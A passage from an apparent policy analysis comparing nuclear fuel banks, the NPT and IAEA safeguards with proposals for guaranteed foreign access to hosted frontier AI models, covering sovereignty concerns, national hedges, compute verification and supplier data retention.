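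| Who decides on a release | IAEA Director General | IAEA Director General; Russia then delivers | US Energy Secretary, with State Department agreement for exports |
| Price | Cost of restocking | Market price | Market price |
| Renunciation of enrichment | Not required | Not required | Not among the published conditions |
| Known requests | None | None | One, withdrawn |

The Angarsk stock was worth about $250 million when Russia and the IAEA signed the agreement in March 2010. Russia must hand over uranium when the IAEA's Director General asks for it. The IAEA then takes ownership and immediately passes it to the recipient. *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk* (Harvey, 2010) noted that a recipient does not have to give up enrichment or accept the Additional Protocol. The arrangement protects well against an American or European cut-off, but a state in a dispute with Russia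 would have to trust Russia to honour its promise to the IAEA.

The American reserve offers foreigners less. A foreign reactor operator has to apply through an American company, which needs an export licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to the Energy Department's notice in the Federal Register (2011). A state that the United States had cut off would therefore need American approval to draw on the reserve. The reserve could still help if a Russian or European supplier failed.

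### How to read a reserve that nobody uses

The Kazakh plant has reported no requests since the IAEA bank opened in December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The only application to the American reserve came too early, and the applicant withdrew it, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Supporting Statement for the Extension of Collection of Information* (2024). Neither Russia nor the IAEA has announced a delivery from Angarsk.

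Political cut-offs were already rare before the first reserve opened, so there was little left to deter. Yudin counted only a few, all more than thirty years earlier. This weakens the argument that the reserves succeeded by leaving suppliers little to gain from cutting off a customer who has a backup.

Lack of need explains the record better. All three reserves are a last resort, and the Energy Department says no buyer has ever found every supplier in the world unable to deliver. When the Angarsk reserve opened, Steve Kidd of the World Nuclear Association found it hard to imagine a state needing it, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian nuclear fuel reserve in place*.

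Distrust may also play a part, but this would be clear only if a state lost all its suppliers and still did not request fuel. The absence of requests also doesn't show whether the reserves have kept any state from building an enrichment plant. Evidence of that would be a state that considered enrichment and decided against it because of the guarantee.

Enriched uranium may become harder to buy. American reactor operators imported about 80% of their enriched uranium in 2024, including about 20% from Russia, and the United States will phase out Russian imports from 2028, according to *Kelly, Lummis Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Modernize America’s Nuclear Fuel Supply*, from Senator Kelly's office. If more buyers refuse to deal with one of the four big suppliers, the reserves could matter more.

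### Guarantees for hosted models

The fuel schemes distinguish three reasons for a disruption in supply. A supplier may have commercial or technical trouble, which the market should correct. It may have evidence that the recipient broke its non-proliferation commitments, which justifies the cut-off. Or it may have a political motive, and the backup applies only in that case.

The suspension of Claude models in June 2026 fits none of these well, because the stated reason was a flaw in the product. A model can become more dangerous when somebody finds a new way to misuse it, while enriched uranium in a warehouse does not. A guarantee for models would therefore have to let suppliers withdraw an unsafe one, but require them to offer an older or repaired version and to treat foreign customers no worse than their own citizens.

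Within such rules, a guarantee could take several forms.

**Mutual backup among suppliers.** Developers could agree to take on each other's customers after an unjustified cut-off. This would protect a recipient if one company went bankrupt, ran into legal trouble or changed its policy. A government with authority over all the companies in the agreement could still cut the recipient off, so at least one company would have to be in another country. The suppliers would have to keep spare computing capacity and give up some control over whom they serve. The recipient would have to test its software on a second model beforehand and trust a second company with its data.

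In the earlier worked example, a year with a cut-off was worth 20 to the recipient, which could accept a yearly cut-off risk of up to 25%. If a tested backup raises that value to 60, the bargain is worth 100 − 40*p*, where *p* is the yearly cut-off risk, and the recipient can accept a risk of up to 50%.

A backup also changes how much a state can expect to lose by cheating. Suppose again that a cheating state has an 80% chance of losing access and a complying state has a 25% chance. Without a backup, the cheating state's expected loss is 44 higher than the complying state's. If the backup serves only states that comply, the difference rises to 54, because cheating now also forfeits the backup. If it serves everyone, the difference falls to 22. A guarantee can therefore strengthen the supplier's threat, but only if someone can reliably tell which states have kept their promises.

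A supplier could promise to give, say, 90 days' notice before ending access, unless a neutral body found a breach. Notice would give a ministry time to move its systems elsewhere, as India had time to replace its fuel for Tarapur. It would also give a state that planned to cheat 90 more days to use the model or distill it. The supplier's government would have to accept the notice period too, probably with an exception for emergencies, and recipients would worry about how often it used the exception.

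**Weights held by a neutral host.** A supplier could deposit a copy of its model with an international body, in a data centre in a third country. If the supplier stopped service without good cause, the host would run the model for the recipient. This is the closest equivalent of the IAEA bank, and it gives the recipient the best protection against the supplier's own government. It is also the riskiest option for the supplier, because spies could steal the complete model from the host and the supplier can no longer be sure of shutting it off. The supplier could reduce the risk of theft by sealing the weights inside secure chips, much as enrichment companies install centrifuges abroad as "black boxes" that the local owners may not open.

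The host's government could interfere too. A German proposal addressed this risk by putting an enrichment plant on extraterritorial land under IAEA supervision. Part-ownership would be a weaker protection. Iran agreed in 1977 to buy a 10% stake in the enrichment company Eurodif, which entitled it to a tenth of the output. Iran withdrew after its revolution. When it later demanded uranium, Eurodif, which operated under French law, refused, saying the contract had expired.

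The Group of 77's complaint about uranium also applies to model weights, because the host would still need thousands of chips, engineers who know the model, and up-to-date filters against misuse to run a working service. If the chips came from the same country as the model, that country could refuse to replace them.

**Reserved computing capacity.** A recipient could pay to keep chips in reserve, at home or in a friendly country, to protect itself against a shortage like that of 1974. The chips would not restore access to a model the supplier had withdrawn, but they could run an open-weight one. Idle chips are expensive and soon out of date. A large reserve could also be used to train models, so a supplier that didn't want the recipient to build its own would have to limit or monitor the reserve.

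A recipient that mainly fears suddenly losing access could combine advance notice, reserved capacity and an open-weight model, without anyone depositing valuable weights abroad. If the supplier cut it off, though, it would still lose access to the best models, which is what the supplier offers in exchange for restraint.

### Why a stored model loses value

Uranium hexafluoride keeps for a long time, so a reserve filled in 2010 is still worth roughly what the market charges for new material.

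A stored model does not decay either, and will translate a leaflet as well in five years as it does today. But its value as a backup depends on how much better it is than what the recipient could get elsewhere, and that advantage disappears quickly. The best open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If a supplier deposited its newest model once a year, for about eight months of each year the reserve would hold nothing better than what the recipient could download for free. For cyber abilities, where the lag is six to seven months, this would be true for five or six months of the year.

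The supplier could deposit every new model as it came out, but each deposit would expose its most valuable product to theft. If it deposited only older models, the reserve would hardly be better than open weights.

This matters less for short interruptions. Fable was offline for 19 days, and a stored copy would have lost little of its value in that time. Fuel banks are also a temporary measure, since one reactor load can't sustain a national programme. But they give a state time to find another seller of the same product, and there may be no other seller of the most advanced model.

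### The trusted-partner plan

Three days after the June directive, leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, met at Evian in France. Around the opening dinner on 15 June, several delegations talked with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about whether selected "trusted partners" could use advanced American models. The partners might be countries or companies, according to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

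At a lunch two days later, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that sharing was in both sides' interest because European and American financial systems are interconnected. The National reported that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said the technology should be available to all countries and that Europe needed to catch up. The Europeans were asking for access while planning to build more of their own AI. They offered a market and help in staying ahead of China, but did not offer to limit what they would build.

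In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, Kerry (2026), a former acting US commerce secretary, urged the administration to work with trusted partners in the G7, including on safety reviews of the leading models. The Commerce Department had lifted its controls the day before the commentary appeared, which removed the immediate reason for a deal.

The phrase "trusted partners" appeared again in August, when the White House showed AI companies a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and "national security risks", but doesn't clearly define either term, according to Axios' *Scoop*. During a 30-day government review, a company would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who used it. Some trusted partners would get early access, but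 it was unclear who they would be or whether any foreign government could qualify. The White House did not plan to publish the framework.

In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described a programme that let companies use the most advanced models before release. Demand to join was high, and there was confusion about who qualified. Allied leaders had discussed the idea as a way round export controls, but it had become, at least in practice, a privilege for selected companies.

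The framework would give trusted partners models that nobody else can use yet, whereas the fuel bank only replaces fuel that a state could normally buy. Early access is therefore more attractive, and a better candidate for a conditional benefit. But it is a much weaker guarantee. The IAEA publishes the fuel bank's conditions, and an international official applies them after inspectors have reported on the applicant. The framework has no published conditions, and American officials choose the partners. It also contains no known promise to keep a partner on the list or to restore access after a cut-off.

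It meets few of the demands in the expert report of 2005 either. The closed models it covers are mostly American, so the US government could veto all of that supply. No neutral body decides whether a partner is in good standing. An ally could not find out which safeguards to adopt or which projects to give up in order to qualify, or what conduct would later disqualify it. The United States can reward its friends in this way, but it can't secure a particular restraint without specifying it.

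## Dependence and sovereignty

A supplier that has never cut off anyone's access could still do so at any time. Some governments object to that power itself, however unlikely the supplier is to use it, and so object to the bargain.

### Reliance, dependence and domination

A ministry that translates its leaflets with one company's model relies on that company, but this would do the ministry little harm if it could switch to another model within a week.

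A state depends on a supplier if losing that supplier would harm it, and the dependence is one-sided if losing the state as a customer would barely affect the supplier. The EU wanted Claude Mythos to help protect its computer systems, and neither Anthropic nor the US government would have lost much by refusing. The EU had to wait until September for access, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

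When two sides depend on each other, each can hurt the other. American companies need chips that TSMC makes with machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the most advanced of those machines need light sources that ASML makes in San Diego. A government that stopped this trade would damage its own industry too.

Domination is a different kind of problem. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit defined it as being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, even if the other never uses it. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all his life, but only because the master lets him. Pettit later applied the idea to relations between states. The idea also fits the position of foreign users of Claude since July 2026. They have their access back, but the US Commerce Department can withdraw it again at will, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

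In the earlier worked example, a state accepted the bargain if the yearly chance of a cut-off was low enough. A friendlier government in Washington would lower that chance, but it would not end domination, because foreign users would still depend on its goodwill for access. A rule that let an outside body overturn unjustified cut-offs would reduce domination even if cut-offs remained as frequent.

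### The sovereignty objection

After the suspension in June, Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, said Europe could not keep building on "access that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government". The think tank CEPA quotes her among the Parliament's most pro-technology voices. Her complaint can be set out as an argument:

1. Essential services will come to run on the hosted model.
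2. Another state can stop the model, alter it or read what passes through it.
3. No neutral body can review that state's decision.
4. A state whose essential services are open to such interference does not fully govern itself.
5. So a state that accepts hosted access in place of its own models surrenders part of its self-government.

A government can answer the claim about essential services by keeping those services off hosted models, or by requiring them to work without one. It might let hospitals draft letters with a hosted model but not dispatch ambulances with it. In practice, though, hospitals, banks and grid operators each choose their own software, and the government finds out later how much they depend on hosted models. Blancato (2026), in *EU Tech Sovereignty Package*, estimates that Europe already imports over 80% of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property,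 mainly from the United States.

A supplier that runs a model for a recipient can cut off access, alter the model and read the recipient's requests. The recipient can limit the last two powers. It can ask for the model to run inside a secure enclave, which hides requests from the operator. It can also fix the model's version by contract and test regularly whether the answers have changed. But a supplier under pressure from its government may change the product anyway. Anthropic got the June controls lifted partly by adding a filter that also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. Foreign customers had to accept the result, though they took no part in the negotiation. The recipient has no technical remedy against being cut off as long as the supplier runs the model.

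Present law provides no neutral reviewer, but a treaty could. The IAEA's Director General already decides who may draw on the fuel bank, but he rules only on the agency's own uranium and can't order a supplier to resume deliveries. American courts can hear a challenge to an export order, although in June the department lifted its directive a week after a customer sued. Trade agreements usually exempt whatever a government does for its essential security.

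A supplier state would have to accept outside judgement of its own security decisions, which few governments like. When the EU was preparing for technology talks with Washington in July, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". American officials could say the same about export controls.

States already depend on imported energy, foreign payment networks and foreign cloud services and are still considered self-governing, which is the best reply to the claim about self-government. A binding treaty does not in itself surrender sovereignty either. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in 1923 that a state exercises its sovereignty when it enters into such commitments.

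This reply works well for the risk that access is cut off, but less well for the risk that someone alters the model. Unlike imported gas, a model can draft a minister's briefing. If officials use a foreign model to summarise evidence and compare policies, whoever adjusts it can influence their decisions without cutting off access.

The comparison also leaves out a term of the bargain, the state's promise not to train advanced models. A country that imports gas may still drill for its own. When Visa and Mastercard suspended business in Russia in March 2022, cards issued by Russian banks kept working inside the country because Russia had built its own processing system after a scare in 2014. A state that had promised not to train advanced models could not prepare in this way. The objection is therefore weak against hosted access as such, but much stronger against a bargain that makes a state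 dependent and forbids it to build a substitute.

### Local hosting under foreign law

Hosting a model inside the recipient's country keeps data there and determines which country's police can enter the building, but not whose orders the company must obey.

An American company that runs a data centre in Frankfurt is subject to both German and American law. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid legal order can make a provider hand over data it controls, wherever it stores them. A customer can encrypt its stored files with a key the provider does not have, but an ordinary hosted model needs readable text to produce an answer. Export law can also reach across borders. The June directive covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, so a German user of a model hosted in Frankfurt would have lost access along with everyone else.

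The supplier also keeps practical control because its engineers repair the service, send updates and hold the keys to the model weights. If headquarters tells them to stop, the service ends even though the machines are still in Frankfurt.

Austria proposed a more ambitious form of local hosting in June. In a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, it urged the bloc to consider hosting Anthropic itself, according to The News International's *Austria lobbies EU to host Anthropic; Seeking AI sovereignty* (2026). A European branch or data centre would not have stopped the directive. To escape American control, the company would have to move its headquarters, leading staff and model weights, and Washington could forbid the transfer of the weights as an export.

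The European Commission had drawn a similar distinction between location and control on 3 June, nine days before the directive. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud providers into four levels of assurance for public-sector data. The table combines Blancato's description with the one in Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*.

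| Level | What the provider must show | Could a big American cloud company qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its infrastructure is in the EU | Yes |
| 2 | It is independent of countries outside the EU | Possibly, through a venture with a European majority owner |
| 3 | The EU has ownership and control, and staff meet EU criteria | Only if the Commission grants an exception |
| 4 | The whole supply chain is transparent and free of foreign interference | No |

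Local hosting alone meets only level 1. Level 4 would cover about 1% of public-sector data, in areas such as defence and critical infrastructure. National governments would enforce the scheme, and Blancato warns that American companies could win contracts in the more lenient countries. A European cloud company that met level 3 could still lose access to an American model it ran under licence, because the US government could order the developer to end the licence.

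### A right to make fuel and a right to train models

A state can also make the sovereignty objection in legal terms, by claiming a right to build its own technology. Article IV of the NPT provides that nothing in the treaty affects its members' "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and governments still dispute whether that right includes enrichment.

In *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, Goodman (2026) points out that this wording recognises a right states already had as part of their sovereign right to use their own resources. The treaty does not mention enrichment or reprocessing. Goodman, who worked on it for the State Department for decades, takes this to mean that states may generally do both, provided they do not use either for weapons and accept safeguards. American negotiators told other governments in the 1960s that the treaty did not prohibit safeguarded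 enrichment, and President Lyndon Johnson's administration told the Senate the same in 1968. A state that hides nuclear work, as Iran did before 2003, loses the presumption that its programme is peaceful.

Sokolski and Squassoni (2025), in *Actually, the NPT doesn't guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel*, reach the opposite conclusion from the same negotiations. Some governments tried and failed to have the treaty guarantee access to the entire fuel cycle. Diplomats from Britain, Sweden and a few developing countries argued that making fuel brought a state too close to making bombs. Sokolski and Squassoni add that a state with a fuel plant could build bombs within weeks or months, too quickly for inspectors to give enough warning. But officials under George W. Bush and Barack Obama conceded that Iran had a right to enrich uranium, which Sokolski and Squassoni call a mistake.

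The failed amendments are good evidence that the treaty entitles nobody to receive enrichment technology, and Goodman agrees. They are weak evidence that it bans enrichment, since negotiators can refuse to guarantee something without prohibiting it. American assurances at the time also support Goodman's reading that the treaty does not ban enrichment.

Part of the dispute is about what the treaty is for. In a debate at the Carnegie Endowment (2011), Joyner argued that non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful use are presumptively equal parts of the treaty. Ford held that non-proliferation is its core, and that a reading of Article IV that makes bombs easier to build defeats the treaty's purpose.

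Iran interprets the NPT's "inalienable right" most broadly. In a paper for the treaty's 2026 review conference, it argued that the right covers all peaceful nuclear activities, "including enrichment and reprocessing", according to MP-IDSA's *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right'*. The non-aligned states, a large group of mostly developing countries, claimed a sovereign right to set their own fuel-cycle policies.

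The American position wavered during the conference. In *Getting Iran's right to enrich wrong*, Sokolski writes that the US representative, Christopher Yeaw, called Iran's right to enrich "imaginary" on 29 April. In the official text, *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*, Yeaw (2026) makes the narrower complaint that Iran had enriched uranium to a level with no credible civilian use. Sokolski adds that President Trump said on 12 May that Iran could enrich after a moratorium. The conference ended ten days later, the third in a row to finish without an agreed document. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report that wording about Iran was a major reason.

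A right to train one's own model could likewise mean several things. It could be a mere freedom, which states have now because no treaty forbids training. It could be a protection against interference, which American limits on chip exports might violate. Or it could be an entitlement to help, which would require suppliers to provide chips and know-how. Article IV offers little support for such an entitlement. According to Goodman, the United States made clear during the negotiations that the promise of the "fullest possible exchange" would not override export controls or compel anyone to supply technology.

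An AI bargain would ask states to give up the freedom to train models above some size. A state could promise this even if that freedom were called inalienable, because it can choose not to use a right. The United Arab Emirates, for example, made a legally binding promise to the United States in 2009 not to make nuclear fuel. But vague wording would make the promise harder to enforce, because a state that resumed training could say it was exercising a right, as Iran does with enrichment. An AI treaty would therefore need to specify which training runs are permitted and which are forbidden.

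Precise wording would not remove states' reasons for wanting to keep the option. FAS's *NPT 40 Years Later and Beyond* lists three reasons why states hold on to fuel-cycle rights: national pride, distrust of supply and a wish to be able to build a bomb quickly. A better supply guarantee addresses only the distrust.

### Reactions to the June suspension

French President Emmanuel Macron told reporters at the G7 summit on 17 June that American officials were right to recognise the dangers of frontier models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist". He wanted democracies to share advanced AI among themselves and keep it from authoritarian governments, starting with cooperation between their security agencies. He also warned that American AI companies could lose value if they turned access on and off like a light. France would put more money into its own AI industry as insurance, according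 to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026).

Unternehmen-Heute's *Anthropic-Sperre* reported that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted the technology open to all countries and asked the G7 finance ministers to raise the matter with Washington. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, said that access to AI "must also be broad and inclusive", according to IANS's *G7 Summit* (2026).

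Macron's position is compatible with a club of trusted partners, while Modi's is closer to Article IV, which promises peaceful technology to every member. India spent decades outside the nuclear suppliers' club, so it has reason to prefer universal access. Canada's leader concluded instead that relying on a small cluster of powerful American companies was risky, according to Semafor's *White House Anthropic block set to dominate G7*.

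Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for something closer to Pettit's remedy. He told Axios that trusted partners should take part in designing the controls and apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". A state that helps write the rules remains dependent, but it has some check on the power others hold over it.

The argument continued before the NATO summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. American agencies were testing Mythos for cyber defence and digital espionage, while only a few allies, including Britain, could evaluate it at first. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, said NATO needed to adapt to AI and that allies could use the same abilities as their adversaries if they moved first. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, expected the official programme to barely mention the issue.

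NATO members defend one another, so a weakness in one ally's network can endanger the rest. This gives the United States its own reason to share defensive models. But the allies were asking for help from a government that was testing the same model for spying, and hosted access could expose their systems' flaws to that government.

### What the hedges cost

A state can hedge against dependence by training a national model, joining a shared programme, keeping open-weight models ready, or controlling something the supplier needs. The bargain would forbid national and shared models above the agreed size, but could allow the other two hedges.

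National models cost the most. France's leading AI company, Mistral, was reportedly in talks in June to raise money at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's estimated value. Valuations give some idea of how much investors would put behind each company, though they are not training budgets. A national developer also has to import its chips, so the country exchanges dependence on foreign models for dependence on foreign hardware. Hardware dependence is safer in one respect, because chips already delivered keep working after a cut-off unless they can be disabled remotely.

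A smaller model can be worthwhile without matching frontier models. It can keep basic public services running and handle a language that large companies neglect, and building it can train engineers who could later build something better. But it will not give a cyber-defence agency the abilities it wanted from Mythos.

The European technology sovereignty package shows what a pooled effort might cost. Besides the cloud act, it contains a second Chips Act, a strategy for open-source software and a plan for AI in the energy sector. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists the main sums:

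- €120 billion more for semiconductors
- €200 billion for data centres by 2036
- €100 billion for cloud services, AI and "gigafactories", which are very large AI computing centres
- €2 billion over seven years for open-source software

Most of these are targets for what public and private investors together might spend, not money the EU has set aside. The Commission wants to at least triple data-centre capacity by 2035, from about 12 gigawatts. But energy costs more in Europe than in America or China, and without a rule to buy European, the faster permits could mostly help American companies build there. According to Blancato, the Commission left out such a rule to avoid American retaliation.

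Chips are the hardest part. Europe's share of world semiconductor manufacturing has stayed at 8% to 10% since the 1990s, and the first Chips Act, in 2022, did little to change that. The new act would support a European factory for the most advanced AI chips. Blancato expects it to raise manufacturing only modestly and to do more for the design of specialised chips.

A pooled programme also needs its members to agree. France wants to favour European suppliers, while Germany wants a more open market. Smaller members would depend on whichever country hosted the computers, but they could have votes and a court to appeal to. Users of an American API have neither, and this is the main advantage of pooling over buying from a superpower. The programme's aim could also be modest. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, told the G7 gathering that democracies should produce the second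 most capable AI as well as the most capable.

Open-weight models are the cheapest hedge. The €2 billion in the European package comes to less than €300 million a year, about a thousandth of the roughly $300 billion the EU spends annually on mostly American software and IT services. Once a government has downloaded a model, nobody can take it back. The government still needs chips and staff to run it, and its copy will slowly fall behind if the developer stops publishing new versions. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so a European ministry that wants to stay current may have to rely on Chinese companies to keep publishing. The Commission only encourages public bodies to adopt open-source software, and Blancato notes that earlier drafts were firmer.

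Winter-Levy and colleagues at Carnegie recommend control of a link in the chip supply chain as a form of leverage in nearly all their scenarios. Few countries have such control, and it takes decades to build. Taiwan's rests partly on investments it made in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

This leverage also works slowly. If the Netherlands stopped exporting ASML's machines, chip factories would keep using the ones they had, and American AI companies might not run short of chips for months or years. The United States can end access to a model within hours. The Dutch threat is therefore better at deterring a long cut-off than a short one.

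Washington also has some control over chip-making equipment. American legislators recently introduced a bill to extend US export restrictions on Dutch and Japanese machines, which angered both governments, according to CEPA. In late June, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals, while the White House was restricting their access to frontier models. They could have asked for guaranteed access before they signed.

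## Monitoring use and preventing copying

A peaceful-uses bargain needs someone to check that recipients keep their promises, and the access they receive must not help them break those promises. The IAEA has decades of experience with both problems in nuclear technology.

### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material, where it keeps the material and how the plants that handle it are designed. The plants' operators keep accounts of everything that enters and leaves, and about once a year they measure what is actually there. Inspectors check these measurements by weighing containers, reading the radiation they give off and sending samples to a laboratory. They then compare the result with the books:

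material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

Because no measurement is exact, the measured amount of nuclear material rarely matches the recorded amount. If a plant separated 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and could measure it only to within 1%, someone could remove up to 80 kg without the accounts clearly showing a loss. Inspectors therefore also seal containers and install cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits.

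The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses along the way. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more). The 80 kg in the example would be enough for ten bombs. For low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235, or about 1.5 tonnes of reactor fuel at 5%. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within about a month if the material is separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months if it is in spent fuel, and a year if it still needs enriching.

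Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, quotes the physicist Ed Lyman, who says people commonly understand a significant quantity as the amount of material needed for one bomb like that dropped on Nagasaki. A more advanced design needs less. In a paper published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, analysts from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, repeat their argument that the IAEA should divide its figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by about eight, to 1 kg of plutonium and about 3 kg of uranium-235.

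Until the 1990s inspectors concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, as Baker (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it also declares its uranium mines, its nuclear research and any factories that make equipment such as centrifuge parts. Nuclear-weapon states accept narrower versions. The UK's, for example, covers British mines only if they produce for a state without nuclear weapons (UK government, 2018).

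The Protocol also lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and take swabs that can pick up traces of enriched uranium. National intelligence agencies often tell them where to look. Baker found no known major failure in states that had accepted both a comprehensive agreement and the Protocol, though a successful deception would not appear in that record.

### What a supplier can see

A company that hosts a model knows who holds each account, how they pay and roughly where they connect from. It can record when each request arrives, how long it is and which model processes it. It can also store the full text of requests and responses, unless it has agreed not to. Automated filters scan the text as it passes and flag anything that looks dangerous. But if a ministry buys access through a software firm, the hosting company may know only the firm.

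A single request may reveal little, because a spy's programming question can look like anyone else's. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some espionage and extortion campaigns are detected only when filters compare many requests. Anthropic therefore kept all requests and answers for 30 days, on every platform that offered the model, from the release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Business customers who had paid for a service that stored nothing had to accept this or use an older model.

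By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation if, for instance, the filters have flagged it. Each time they do, their access is recorded in a log they can't alter. The company deletes the text after 30 days unless the filters have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

Keeping records for thirty days may be enough to catch a hacker, but an AI agreement would probably need them kept for longer, because states might start to argue about a breach months after it happened. By then the supplier would have deleted the evidence.

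### A lawful customer with a hidden cluster

The supplier's logs do not cover models that a state trains on its own chips. The IAEA faces a similar limit in India, Israel and Pakistan, where its safeguards cover only particular plants and materials. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the agency concluded that everything under safeguards in those countries stayed in peaceful use in 2024. All three have nuclear weapons, which they made with material that was not under safeguards.

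Suppose a state has promised to declare every large chip cluster and to train no model above 10²⁴ FLOP. Its health ministry sends the supplier two million requests a month about patient records, leaflets and disease statistics. The supplier checks them all and finds nothing wrong. Meanwhile, the defence ministry runs 1,600 H100 chips in an undeclared building. At the speed assumed earlier, 10²² operations a week for 16 such chips, this cluster would reach the limit in one week and ten times the limit in ten weeks.

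The defence ministry's engineers might reveal their work by asking the hosted model for help with their cluster, but they could avoid this by asking an open-weight model on their own machines instead.

To find the cluster, inspectors could account for chips as the IAEA accounts for plutonium. If the state had imported 20,000 chips and could prove it had scrapped 100, it should have 19,900. If inspectors counted only 18,300, 1,600 would be missing. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because an inspector can count them exactly and read their serial numbers. The method depends on a registry of exports like the one Haydn Belfield proposed, and it would miss smuggled chips that were never registered.

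Electricity use would probably not reveal this cluster. Including servers and cooling, 1,600 chips draw about 2 megawatts, no more than a large hospital might. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need well over 100 megawatts and would be much harder to hide.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes combining data on power grids, chip exports and patterns of cloud use with data that operators volunteer. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and others when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically, because governments have rarely demanded one when a great power protected the suspect.

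Inspectors would also have to check what the declared chips were doing, since a state could train a forbidden model at a known site. Baker discusses mechanisms built into chips that could help verify compliance without exposing the owner's data or software. Baker expects the difficulties to be no worse than those negotiators overcame in nuclear arms control, given enough research on these mechanisms and a modest early inspection system to build on. If the state rented chips abroad, the cloud companies would have to report large training runs.

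AI inspectors would face some problems that nuclear inspectors don't. They would have to judge what a model can do as well as count equipment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect the rules to need continuous revision, because AI abilities change every 6 to 24 months. They also doubt that an agency could keep its staff. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

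### The confidentiality problem

IAEA inspectors work for an international body, and they mostly learn how much nuclear material a plant holds and where. An AI supplier is a company under one government's laws, and it can read a ministry's draft policies or learn about weaknesses in the ministry's computer systems.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) illustrates how much a supplier can learn. The company examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of states it considers adversarial and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had military uses. The company says that researchers had inadvertently disclosed secrets, and that AI companies will increasingly see threats that governments and international bodies can't. It shared intelligence on misuse with authorities where it thought this appropriate.

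According to the same report, the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, so Anthropic saw requests from people who didn't know they were using it. One user, probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Another user exposed working login details for a Russian government database.

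Anthropic presents its ability to read users' requests as a defence against misuse, and in these cases it may well have been. But a supplier's government would also find those requests useful for spying. A state that accepted a bargain would have to let the supplier read its requests, because that is how the supplier checks that the state is keeping its promise.

Customers with much less to hide from the US government also objected. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the 30-day data retention rule had prevented banks, healthcare providers and law firms from using Fable 5, and that Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of the model.

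### What Microsoft could see of an Israeli military unit

A supplier that respects its customers' privacy may fail to notice misuse. In May 2025 Microsoft said that it had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had used its cloud and AI services to harm people in Gaza, but that it could not see how customers used software on their own servers.

That August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Microsoft began a second review. On 25 September it withdrew some cloud storage and AI services from a unit of Israel's defence ministry, but continued to provide the ministry with other services.

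Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company had not looked at the customer's content. The reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and emails. These showed that the ministry was using storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's report.

Microsoft could not tell from the records what the recordings contained or why the unit had made them. It needed journalists with inside sources to find out, much as the IAEA often needs intelligence agencies to direct it to secret plants. The unit had also reportedly moved the data elsewhere within days of the Guardian's first report, weeks before Microsoft acted.

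### Ways to check without reading everything

In September 2026, Anthropic responded to its customers' complaints by announcing a system that lets them keep the logs. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how a customer can store its requests and the answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated filters search these logs for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the text.

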